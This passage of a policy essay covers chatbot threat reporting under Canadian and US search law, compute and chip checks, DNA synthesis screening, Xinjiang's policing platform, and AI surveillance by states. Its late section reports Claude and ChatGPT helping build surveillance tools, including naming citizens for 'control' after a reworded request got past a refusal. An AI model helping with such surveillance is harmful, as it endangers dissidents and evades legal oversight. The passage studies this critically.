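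Fear of being reported may also stop people from seeking help. The Tyee (2026) warned that the most vulnerable users may stop disclosing their thoughts if doing so can bring the police, and noted that nobody had studied this effect. Evidence about therapists suggests that it could be serious. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duties to warn, which are meant to prevent violence, raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped talking or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of therapists, so it cannot settle what chatbot users would do.

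A legislature can reduce defensive reporting by penalising bad procedures instead of individual misjudgements. Geist argues that OpenAI should answer for whether it had a proper process and followed it. A narrow duty could require companies to have a trained person assess every serious threat, consult a clinician, report threats that meet a credible-risk threshold and recheck old cases when the criteria change. A company that did all this and still misjudged someone would not be fined. Anyone wrongly reported should be able to have the record cleared, but Bill C-34's complaints procedure covers only sexual content involving children and intimate images shared without consent.

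According to CIPPIC, the talks with OpenAI reportedly also covered having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone told the police. Independent experts would have less reason than a company to report people just to protect themselves. But if the government appointed them, a state body would be reading people's conversations before any court had considered their cases. The company could reduce the intrusion by withholding names until the experts recommended a referral.

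### When a company's search becomes the state's

In an interview for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, head of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Compulsion matters constitutionally because Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, like the Fourth Amendment in the United States, protects people from unreasonable searches by the state but not by a company acting for itself.

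In the United States, a search by a private company can count as a government search even if the government did not order it. Federal rules in the 1980s required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and permitted tests after some lesser incidents. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and had made clear that it wanted them done and wanted to share in the results. The Fourth Amendment therefore required the government to justify the tests, and the Court upheld both kinds as reasonable on safety grounds.

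Canadian courts ask whether the encounter would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. The test comes from *R. v. Broyles* (1991), in which police sent a prisoner's friend to question him and secretly record the conversation. OpenAI's review in June 2025 would almost certainly count as private, since the company was enforcing its own rules and nothing suggests any official asked it to look. If a government told OpenAI which phrases to search for, the search would not have happened in the same way without the state, so section 8 would probably apply.

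Bill C-34 falls between these two cases. Because section 12 leaves companies free not to search, the government could argue that any search is the company's own. American law on child abuse material also requires reports but not searches, and courts there have generally treated companies' scans as private for that reason. The argument would weaken if regulations punished companies for missing threats that only a scan could find. In Canada, legally forcing a company to hand over a customer's private conversation would probably also count as a seizure, no matter who first found it.

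The government would then have to satisfy the test in its own Charter Statement, which the justice minister must give Parliament to explain a bill's effects on rights. The statement tabled in October, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), explains that a law authorising a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. That standard could allow a duty to report credible threats to life, but probably not a duty to report any suspicion, because a narrower duty would catch nearly as many attackers.

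The two countries also differ on what the police may do after a company's staff have looked. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), workers at a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court let the agents repeat the inspection without a warrant, because the owner no longer had privacy in what the workers had seen. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards at a Canadian bus station found marijuana in a locker and called the police. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the guards were acting privately but held that the police still needed a warrant to take the drugs. After an OpenAI reviewer reads a user's conversation, a Canadian may therefore keep some protection against the police that an American would lose, although emergencies can justify immediate action in both countries.

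These rules give a government a reason to prefer pressure to legislation. If it orders companies to search, defendants can challenge the order, and a court may exclude the evidence even against someone who was planning a massacre. Private persuasion may get the government similar information with much less scrutiny. OpenAI promised changes within two days of the February meeting, while the justice minister was threatening regulation. No statute required those changes, so a user who objected to them would have had no law to challenge.

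## Checks on buyers of AI computing power and synthetic DNA

A government can also look for dangerous people without reading their conversations, by checking who buys the supplies they would need. For AI the main supply is computing power, and for a biological weapon it may be synthetic DNA. US officials and legislators have proposed checks on buyers of both, and in November 2026 the White House issued binding rules for some buyers of DNA. The DNA checks are much better suited to the threat, because making a pathogen takes materials, while most people who misuse AI need only an account with a model that is already trained.

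### Cloud customers and large training runs

Many people and businesses rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft instead of buying their own machines. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that these companies verify who their foreign customers are. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), rests on an executive order of January 2021 about malicious foreign cyber activity. It has four main parts:

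1. A cloud company would verify the identity of each foreign customer. Ankura's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* lists the minimum information, which includes a name, an address, an e-mail address and the means and source of payment. Foreign resellers would have the same duty.
2. The company would certify its checks every year, and the department could inspect them when it saw a need, according to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*.
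3. The company would report any transaction that could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model with the potential to help hackers.
4. The department could ban or restrict sales to customers from particular countries, and could exempt companies with good security practices.

Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* compares the identity checks to those that banks carry out against money laundering. The information is about as sensitive as what a bank holds and much less sensitive than a chatbot's logs. But a company would have to ask all its customers for some information to find out which are foreign, so the checks would affect Americans too.

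The proposed rule is not binding until the department issues a final version, and it has lost part of its legal basis. The duty to report training runs came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks are based on the 2021 order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term. A later version could therefore keep the identity checks and drop the reports.

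Reports on training runs would help the US government notice a foreign state or company building a powerful model on American machines. They would do little to stop the hackers described in Anthropic's reports, who used a finished model through ordinary or stolen accounts. The identity checks could be more useful against criminals, because hackers often rent servers to launch attacks and could also rent them to run an open-weight model. After an attack, a verified name would give investigators a lead. But the cloud company would still not know what the customer was doing, and some criminals already know how to take over another person's verified identity.

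The checks would also burden honest businesses. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, warned that small resellers might struggle to run their own identity programmes and suggested that they adopt the programme of the large provider whose services they resell.

### Where advanced chips end up

Identity checks at cloud companies do not cover buyers who own their chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a company in a third country can buy them and send them there. ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026) reports that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling Nvidia's controlled H100 chips,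 and disputes a 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no evidence of any diversion.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of these chips after export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill does not specify which technology to use. Its supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say companies would carry out the checks themselves and could choose on-site audits for data centres with no internet connection.

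One method, which Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have already demonstrated on H100s, uses the time a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Signals travel at most 300,000 km/s, so if the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km and the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a congested network can delay the reply even when the chip is where it should be.

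The Chip Security Act was still a bill in June 2026, when companies that make tracking technology urged its adoption. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by the end of the current term on 3 January 2027.

Location checks intrude very little on individuals, because they apply to expensive equipment that mostly sits in data centres and do not reveal what the chips compute. The main objections are about security and trust. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location feature would give hackers another way into the systems that use the chips. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that foreign buyers will suspect that Washington controls the equipment. On-site audits would avoid the security problem, and publishing how the location feature works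 would help reduce buyers' suspicion.

These checks are a reasonable way to enforce an export ban. They would rarely detect a would-be poisoner or a small gang of hackers, who need few chips or none, so a government can't fairly present them as protection against such people. They could delay a hostile state that wanted to train a dangerous model. If that state later published the model, the delay would also have held back individuals who wanted to misuse it.

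### How a company screens a DNA order

DNA is a string of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A customer sends a company the sequence of letters, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. A company that screens its orders follows roughly these steps:

1. Software compares the order with the sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. A close match is a "sequence of concern".
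2. The company verifies the customer's identity. The review *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent policies agree on doing this for every customer, and on asking those who order a sequence of concern to show that they and their purpose are legitimate.
3. If there is a match, the company holds the order while its staff look into it. They may ask the biosafety officer at the customer's university, who oversees work with dangerous organisms, whether the customer has permission.
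4. If the answer satisfies them, the company makes the DNA. Otherwise it refuses the order and may report the customer, in the United States usually to the FBI.

Synthetic DNA companies developed checks on buyers before governments asked for them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these checks to the years after 2002, when scientists in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic material. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to have a small, harmless piece of the smallpox genome sent to a house in London. That summer, several manufacturers formed a consortium, hoping to agree on common safeguards before anything went wrong.

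Screening DNA orders soon produced false alarms. Human experts had to examine each match, which became harder to afford as the price of DNA fell. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper check that would automatically compare orders with a preselected, continually updated list, without expert review. Critics thought it would miss too much, and the manufacturers withdrew the proposal within months. Screening still has gaps, so it can make a biological attack harder but cannot rule one out.

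### What the law requires in late 2026

American companies have long been barred from supplying certain toxins and export-controlled sequences to people without permission, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*. Beyond that, federal advice on screening was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which used the government's spending power instead of a direct order. Scientists with federal funding for life-sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from companies that said they followed the framework.

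Under the framework, companies were to screen sequences of at least 200 letters from April 2025 and sequences of at least 50 letters from October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also wanted screening to cover research without federal money, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens.

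The replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, sets out its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Most importantly, companies can no longer just declare that they screen. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will maintain the list of dangerous sequences, approve screening systems and test them with simulated attacks. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New synthesizers must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

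The policy also makes reporting stricter. Approved screening systems will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. Suppliers must keep their screening records for at least eight years. The health department will publish a list of suppliers that comply, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

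British and European rules differ in whom they bind, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, October 2026).

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | National policy, November 2026 | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 |
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and the companies that want to sell to them | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
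| What it asks for | Approved screening of orders of 50 letters or more, customer checks, reports and records | Checks on orders and customers, with closer checks where the risk is higher | Mandatory screening, with audits by member states |
| Penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility | None | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
| Timetable | In stages, with full force in October 2027 | Already published | Adoption expected in 2027 |

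In late 2026, none of the three has a fully working legal duty that covers every buyer. Voluntary screening covers more of the market than the law does. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis by volume. Two large Chinese manufacturers, BGI and Tsingke, take part even though China has no national policy on screening.

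American rules also affect foreign companies that want American customers. US buyers account for 30–40% of world purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins think a rule covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The funder Sentinel Bio measures progress by the share of companies that screen, and *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030. That is harder to achieve than screening 80% of the DNA sold, because a few large manufacturers make most of the DNA and many small ones make the rest.

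Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would require screening by law. NTI wants Congress to merge them and cover every supplier, whoever the buyer is. It points out that a future president can revise the November policy and that NIST's work depends on funding. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups know the risks well, but they also have something to gain. AI companies may face less pressure to monitor their own users if someone else checks the DNA, and large manufacturers can afford rules that might put a small rival out of business.

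### Screening an order without reading it

Screening involves two secrets. An order may contain a trade secret, such as the design of an unreleased vaccine, so customers do not want an outside checker to read it. A complete list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker, so its keepers do not want to give every seller a copy. SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in 2022, uses cryptography to compare the order with the list while keeping both private. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain the method. A toy version with ordinary multiplication shows the main idea:

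1. The seller's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each into a number. Suppose one piece becomes 12.
2. The software picks a random secret number, 5, and multiplies the two. It sends the result, 60, to a key server.
3. The key server multiplies 60 by its own secret key, 7, and returns 420.
4. The seller's software divides by 5 and gets 84. This is 12 × 7, although the key server never saw the 12 and never sent the 7.
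5. The software sends 84 to a database of dangerous sequences that have all gone through the same process. If 84 is there, the piece matches a dangerous sequence.

With ordinary numbers, the seller could work out the key by dividing 84 by 12. SecureDNA uses an operation that nobody can feasibly reverse. It also splits the key among several servers, so a thief would have to break into a minimum number of them, for example three out of five, before the key next changed. Limits on the number of queries stop a seller from discovering the list by trying millions of guesses.

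The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", along with a signed, dated record that the seller screened the order. An inspector can use that record to check that a company is screening without seeing what its customers buy. But the seller still knows the sequence, since it has to make the DNA, and when an order matches, whoever runs the database can see which entries the order matched.

Baum and colleagues tried the system on more than 150,000 pieces of DNA, totaling 67 million letters, that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have denied 0.41% of them, or roughly 600, and flagged another 0.91% but let them through. Every denied piece closely resembled the dangerous sequence it matched, so the developers counted no random false alarms. They estimate that worldwide use would produce fewer than 100 first denials a day.

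These results are about harmless orders, so they do not show how often SecureDNA would catch an attacker. A system that never denied anything would score even better on them. The zero also depends on the definition of a false alarm. The developers counted an alarm as false if the DNA did not really resemble a hazard, but a customer cares whether the system has stopped an innocent person. Almost all of the 600 pieces presumably came from laboratories doing legitimate work, though many seemed to be repeat orders from the same customers.

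SecureDNA allows exemptions for such customers. A laboratory that studies bird flu can ask its biosafety officer to approve a digital certificate for that virus, and its later orders pass automatically. Each use of the certificate sends a notice to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department. The people who authorise the purchase are therefore not police, and they already know the laboratory's work.

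In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, outside researchers Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the servers could not reliably verify who was contacting them. Under certain conditions, this could have let an attacker get around the limits on queries. The researchers did not break the cryptography, and SecureDNA has since fixed the weakness. A more lasting concern is that one foundation creates the key, issues the main certificates and releases the software, so everyone who uses the system has to trust that foundation.

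### Why DNA checks are easier to justify

DNA screening affects far fewer people than scanning AI conversations, because most people never order synthetic DNA, while more than a billion use AI. At SecureDNA's estimated rate, screening would produce at most 36,500 denials a year worldwide, whereas the hypothetical classifier produced a million false alarms in one scan of a service with a billion users. Would-be attackers are still extremely rare among DNA customers. If one denial a year went to a would-be attacker, up to 36,499 would go to innocent customers.

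But an innocent customer can usually clear up the problem. A biosafety officer can confirm within a day that a laboratory has permission to work on a virus, while nobody can provide similar confirmation that a violent paragraph was only a story. The first consequence is a delayed parcel, which does much less harm than a visit from the police. Customers also know about the check before they order, as they do with verified access to AI models.

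The purpose of screening is also narrower. The software compares orders with a list of particular organisms and toxins, so it couldn't flag angry or unpopular opinions unless someone changed the list. An order reveals much less about a person than a chatbot's logs do. It may contain valuable commercial information, but rarely anything about the customer's health, marriage or politics.

DNA checks also improve on Mill's register of poisons, because the seller can stop a dangerous order before delivery. If newer AI models make laboratory work easier for novices, controls on materials will matter more.

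DNA screening is also easier to test than most surveillance. NIST can place simulated orders for dangerous DNA and count how many suppliers catch them, and Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to pass such a test by 2030. Nobody could test the NSA's phone-records programme so directly. A government should publish overall scores because they would show whether screening does what its supporters promise, although a good score would not prove that it had stopped a real attack.

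The November policy weakens this case in one respect. If an approved screening system must send every flagged order to the FBI, the bureau will get the names of many vaccine and flu researchers before anyone has checked with their biosafety officers. NIST still has to write the reporting procedures, and it could let suppliers resolve routine matches first. Suppliers would then report customers who could not explain an order, which is a far better reason for referral than a sequence's resemblance to a virus.

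### Small laboratories, secret lists and other uses

Screening burdens some buyers more than others. A start-up with four employees may lack the biosafety office, legal department and purchasing system that help a large university direct staff to approved suppliers. Under the US policy, one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, so administrators may forbid purchases that the rules allow. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped create SecureDNA, welcomes the policy but expects it to create a lot of extra work for biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*.

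Small manufacturers face a similar problem. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules could entrench large companies, which can more easily pay for compliance, and they recommend outside screening services that small firms can share. SecureDNA's free screening software also helps, and its developers estimate that one desktop computer would be enough to run it for most suppliers. Small buyers would still need someone to vouch for them. If a government makes approval compulsory, it should provide it free. Otherwise, small laboratories will pay for a safety measure that benefits everyone.

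Secret lists raise a harder problem. Locke wanted governments to rule by published laws, and customers can't obey or challenge a rule they aren't allowed to read. In SecureDNA's design, scientists can add a newly discovered danger to the list without revealing it to the servers' operators or even to other contributors. This protects the information, but someone could also add a harmless sequence, by mistake or to obstruct a competitor, and few people would be able to notice.

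Probably only a small part of the list needs to be secret. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that most known hazards already appear in public documents. A government could publish the general categories, keep the few new entries secret, and have an outside scientist with clearance approve each secret entry. A customer whose order matched one should be able to appeal to that scientist and get an answer, even if it can't include the reason. Monrad and colleagues want some uncertainty to remain about which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. That is a good reason to withhold individual test results, but not to hide whether the system as a whole works.

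Purchase records can also serve other purposes. Competitors, foreign spies and lawyers in patent disputes could use eight years of orders to learn which companies are developing which drugs. Immigration officers might want to know which foreign students had ordered something on the list. SecureDNA already tells sellers about export restrictions as well as dangers. The proposed cloud rule would go further by letting the Commerce Department use the same customer checks to exclude whole countries.

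Baum and colleagues suggest a way to keep records that officials could not easily use for other purposes. Suppliers would store orders only in encrypted form, and several trusted parties would each hold part of the key. They would release their parts only after a catastrophe, to help investigators find out who ordered the DNA. This would be less convenient for police following up a suspicious order before an attack, but they could still get that order from the supplier's report. The November policy relies on ordinary records instead. When Congress takes up the screening bills, it could limit the use of these records to investigations of biological threats. It could also require suppliers to delete them after eight years, because the policy sets only a minimum period for keeping them.

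## China's policing platform in Xinjiang and other state uses of AI surveillance

Courts can overrule the American and Canadian governments. Locke worried about the ruler whom nobody can overrule, and Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, shows what such a ruler can do with modern surveillance. From about 2016, the police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor the whole population and pick out people for investigation. By 2019, up to one million people were in "political education" camps, in a region with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this programme because they have obtained a copy of the police app and several secret files.

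### How the platform works

The campaign group Human Rights Watch got hold of the app in early 2018 and had a Berlin security company, Cure53, take its code apart. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, describes the process that the code implies:

1. Machines collect data automatically. They include cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, electricity meters, and petrol stations where drivers must swipe an identity card.
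2. Officials collect the rest in person. The app asks them to record each resident's height, blood type, car colour, bank account, religious status and contacts abroad.
3. The platform links everything to the resident's national identity number and looks for anything it counts as abnormal.
4. It sends an officer an "investigative mission". The officer questions the person or a relative and reports whether the police should look further.
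5. When some people pass a checkpoint, the app tells the officer to collect information from them, hold them for questioning or arrest them at once.

The software treated many ordinary things as abnormal. It sent officers to people who used more electricity than usual, stayed abroad "too long", drove a car registered to someone else or had a relative with a new phone number. It listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officers could also report someone for not socialising with neighbours and often avoiding the front door.

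Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and did not connect to the police servers, so it could not see how the central system chose people. But the app's code suggests that much of the system follows simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the owner, investigate". This is cruder than the platform described by an intelligence contractor interviewed by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), who called it a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment. A state therefore does not need advanced AI to do this kind of harm, though advanced AI would let it read what people write as well as track where they go.

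### From a flag to a camp

In 2019 ICIJ published leaked instructions to officials in Xinjiang. One of them, *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, gives the platform's results for one week in June 2017. The platform sent 24,412 names to officials in the south of the region. They sent 15,683 people to "education and training", which meant the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet detain 5,508. Officials therefore sent almost two-thirds of the people named to camps, or 22 people for every one who entered the criminal justice system.

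A second bulletin, published by ICIJ as *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), helps explain why so many flags ended in detention. If officials could not rule out a suspicion of terrorism, they were to put the person in "concentrated training" while they investigated further. Police in an ordinary inquiry would drop a flag that led to no evidence, but under this rule the person had to be cleared to avoid detention, and hardly anyone can prove that they are not a terrorist. China's embassy in London called the documents fabrications and said that the centres taught job skills and prevented terrorism. A specialist in authenticating secret Chinese documents told ICIJ that the documents matched the official templates completely.

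Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses another leaked file, which lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of them, but did not accuse even these people of planning or supporting violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of a relative. One woman, "Ms. T", had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it.

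The list shows that the authorities locked up many people without alleging that they were dangerous. Because it covers people in camps, it may leave out anyone the police charged with a violent crime, so it does not rule out that the platform found some real plotters. *The Karakax List* describes a similar file on 311 people from one county, all of whom had been in a camp and had a relative who went abroad and did not return.

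### How the purpose spread

The campaign followed real violence. Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013. In May 2014 an attack in Urumqi killed 31 people, and the government announced a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, according to Radio Free Asia's *Authorities in Xinjiang increased detentions of Uyghurs before party congress*. Two years later a state-owned military contractor said it had won the contract for a data system to predict terrorist acts.

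Chinese law did little to limit the campaign to that purpose, because it defines extremism so broadly that an "abnormal" beard can count. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that the police at first arrested people who shared terrorist videos, funded a militant group or took part in riots. Later, the official said, each area had to meet a quota of arrests, and officers filled it with people who argued with neighbours, drank or seemed lazy, and called them extremists.

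Once the data existed, other departments found uses for it. Officials used it to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose model members of the Communist Party. One county used it to select "politically reliable" Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. The regional government connected the platform to records of second-hand car sales. The company that built it also sold a system of the same name to the capital of Ningxia, home to many Hui Muslims, though outsiders don't know how officials there use it. This is function creep, and nobody in Xinjiang had to ask residents or a legislature before any of these steps.

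The standard human-rights test for surveillance shows how few restraints there were:

| Requirement | What happened in Xinjiang |
|---|---|
| A basis in law | Chinese law allows phone searches only in criminal investigations and with a warrant, but officials searched phones without one |
| A legitimate aim | Preventing terrorism is legitimate, but most of the behaviour that the app flagged had no clear link to it |
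| Necessity and proportionality | Officials had to collect data from "everyone in every household" |
| Oversight | The constitution requires prosecutors or courts to approve arrests, but police and local officials decided alone |
| A remedy | Detainees had no lawyer or trial, and residents could not see or correct their files |

China's government says the campaign works, and its embassy claimed in 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. Outsiders cannot check this, because the government controls information about violence there. Even if the claim is true, nobody can tell how much the platform contributed, because the authorities were also closing borders and imprisoning people on a huge scale. The claim also leaves out violence in the camps, where former detainees say beatings, torture and rape took place. Locke's warning that an absolute ruler can be more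 dangerous than the people he protects us from fairly describes a state that prevents attacks in this way.

### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

Xinjiang is an extreme case. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether surveillance technology strengthens local governments across China. The researchers used news reports to count 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for facial-recognition systems bought by the police and other security agencies.

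Unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area that usually contains several counties, led its security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), the agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. They had bought only slightly more than usual just before the unrest.

But a place that expects trouble might buy such systems anyway, so the economists also estimated the effect using weather data. On days when there are protests somewhere in China, a local thunderstorm affects whether a particular city has one, and police spending does not affect the weather. This method gave a larger effect of about 0.35 to 0.38, although the median across 100 runs with different random splits of the data was only 0.24.

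It is harder to test whether the systems then reduce unrest, since the most restless places buy the most. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets has less effect where the police already own more facial recognition. Measured in standard deviations, their basic estimate is roughly

change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × extra facial recognition) × change towards protest-friendly weather

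A one-step change in the weather raises unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture one step above average. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. The result for those bodies makes it less likely that the reduction appears simply because well-run or technically advanced places have fewer protests.

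The finding is plausible, but it is weaker than the one about purchases. The weather varied at random, but police forces chose whether to buy facial recognition, and a force that bought it may also have recruited more informers, which the contracts would not show. In two of the four versions of the main estimate, the result passes only a loose test for ruling out chance. The counts of unrest also come from news reports, and frightened journalists may report less of it, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

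We can't learn much about Xinjiang from the study, because it mostly leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the region's security purchases. It also doesn't measure terrorist attacks, so a government could not cite it as evidence that AI surveillance stops bombings. It does support the fear that a tool bought for public security can make it easier to silence complaints, including complaints about the tool.

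### Governments that use Claude and ChatGPT

Xinjiang's authorities needed a military contractor to build their platform, but the surveillance cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show that a smaller state can now get much of the engineering from a commercial chatbot. The consultant in Mali used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects texts, calls and call records, and can recognise people by their voices after they change SIM cards.

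Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the consultant's request, the component that generates an intelligence dossier on any phone number was built to run without one. This one programming decision was enough to bypass the law, because courts get no chance to refuse. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished system.

In Iran, two units that Anthropic linked to domestic security agencies used 16 Claude accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. The other unit built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users. The units also vetted candidates for official posts, much as officials in Xinjiang did.

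Several of the Chinese cases involved people who had complained or might complain. A user connected with a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the user reworded the request, it named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the government or summoning them for questioning. Another user tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria and looked for people with family still in Xinjiang. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this user was a contractor for Chinese state security. If so, the camps in Xinjiang also gave the state a way to threaten people abroad.

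Claude's refusals were inconsistent. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people but helped with much of their surveillance software, and in one of the Chinese cases it complied over many sessions. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) found a similar weakness in ChatGPT, which gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance and 40 of another 55 worded to get around refusals. Some answers began by refusing and then supplied instructions or working code.

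Hussain tested only ChatGPT's public website, between March and May 2026, and did not choose the requests to be typical. Some could have come from an engineer with an ordinary job, so the 60% success rate does not measure how often ChatGPT helps people to do harm. The results illustrate why refusals are an unreliable barrier. A request for a file on a named dissident should at least be easy to recognise, but face-matching code looks much the same whether the customer is an airport or a secret police force.

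### Whether democracies are different

Most citizens of constitutional democracies would say that none of this could happen to them, because their police need a judge's approval to detain someone for long, newspapers can report abuses, and voters can remove the people responsible. Human Rights Watch's explanation supports this view, since it attributes the lack of accountability in Xinjiang to the absence of independent courts and a free press, and to the government's hostility to independent organisations.

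Sania and colleagues compared Xinjiang's platform with systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. They expected large differences between regimes but found many of the same features in different combinations. Authorities reused administrative data for policing, rules had gaps, staff skipped required human checks, and data identified members of vulnerable groups. Some systems also escaped scrutiny because they were scattered among companies and agencies, so no single body was accountable for the whole system.

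Function creep is easy to find in democracies. Hussain cites research on US immigration officers who used facial recognition to search for undocumented migrants in driving-licence databases, which held photographs people had posed for in order to drive. The same review describes an NSA programme called Skynet, which analysed communications data from 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate who had links to terrorism.

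Similar tools can still produce different results. Sania and colleagues chose their cases partly because enough public information existed, and compared the systems' design and use rather than the number of people harmed. A British police van and a checkpoint in Xinjiang may both match faces against a list, but they differ greatly because someone the British police wrongly stop can call a lawyer, complain and sue.

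The Netherlands shows the value and limits of these institutions. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a system that combined data from several government agencies to find likely benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. No court in Xinjiang could have done that. But Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. By then the accusations had gone on for years and driven many families deep into debt.

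Courts, elections and the press therefore change the outcome, but they often act late, as they did with the NSA's phone records. They also work least well for people who cannot vote or sue, such as the migrants in the licence searches and the Pakistanis whose data Skynet analysed. A democracy that builds a joined-up database relies on every later government not to weaken those institutions, because the data would still be there if one did.

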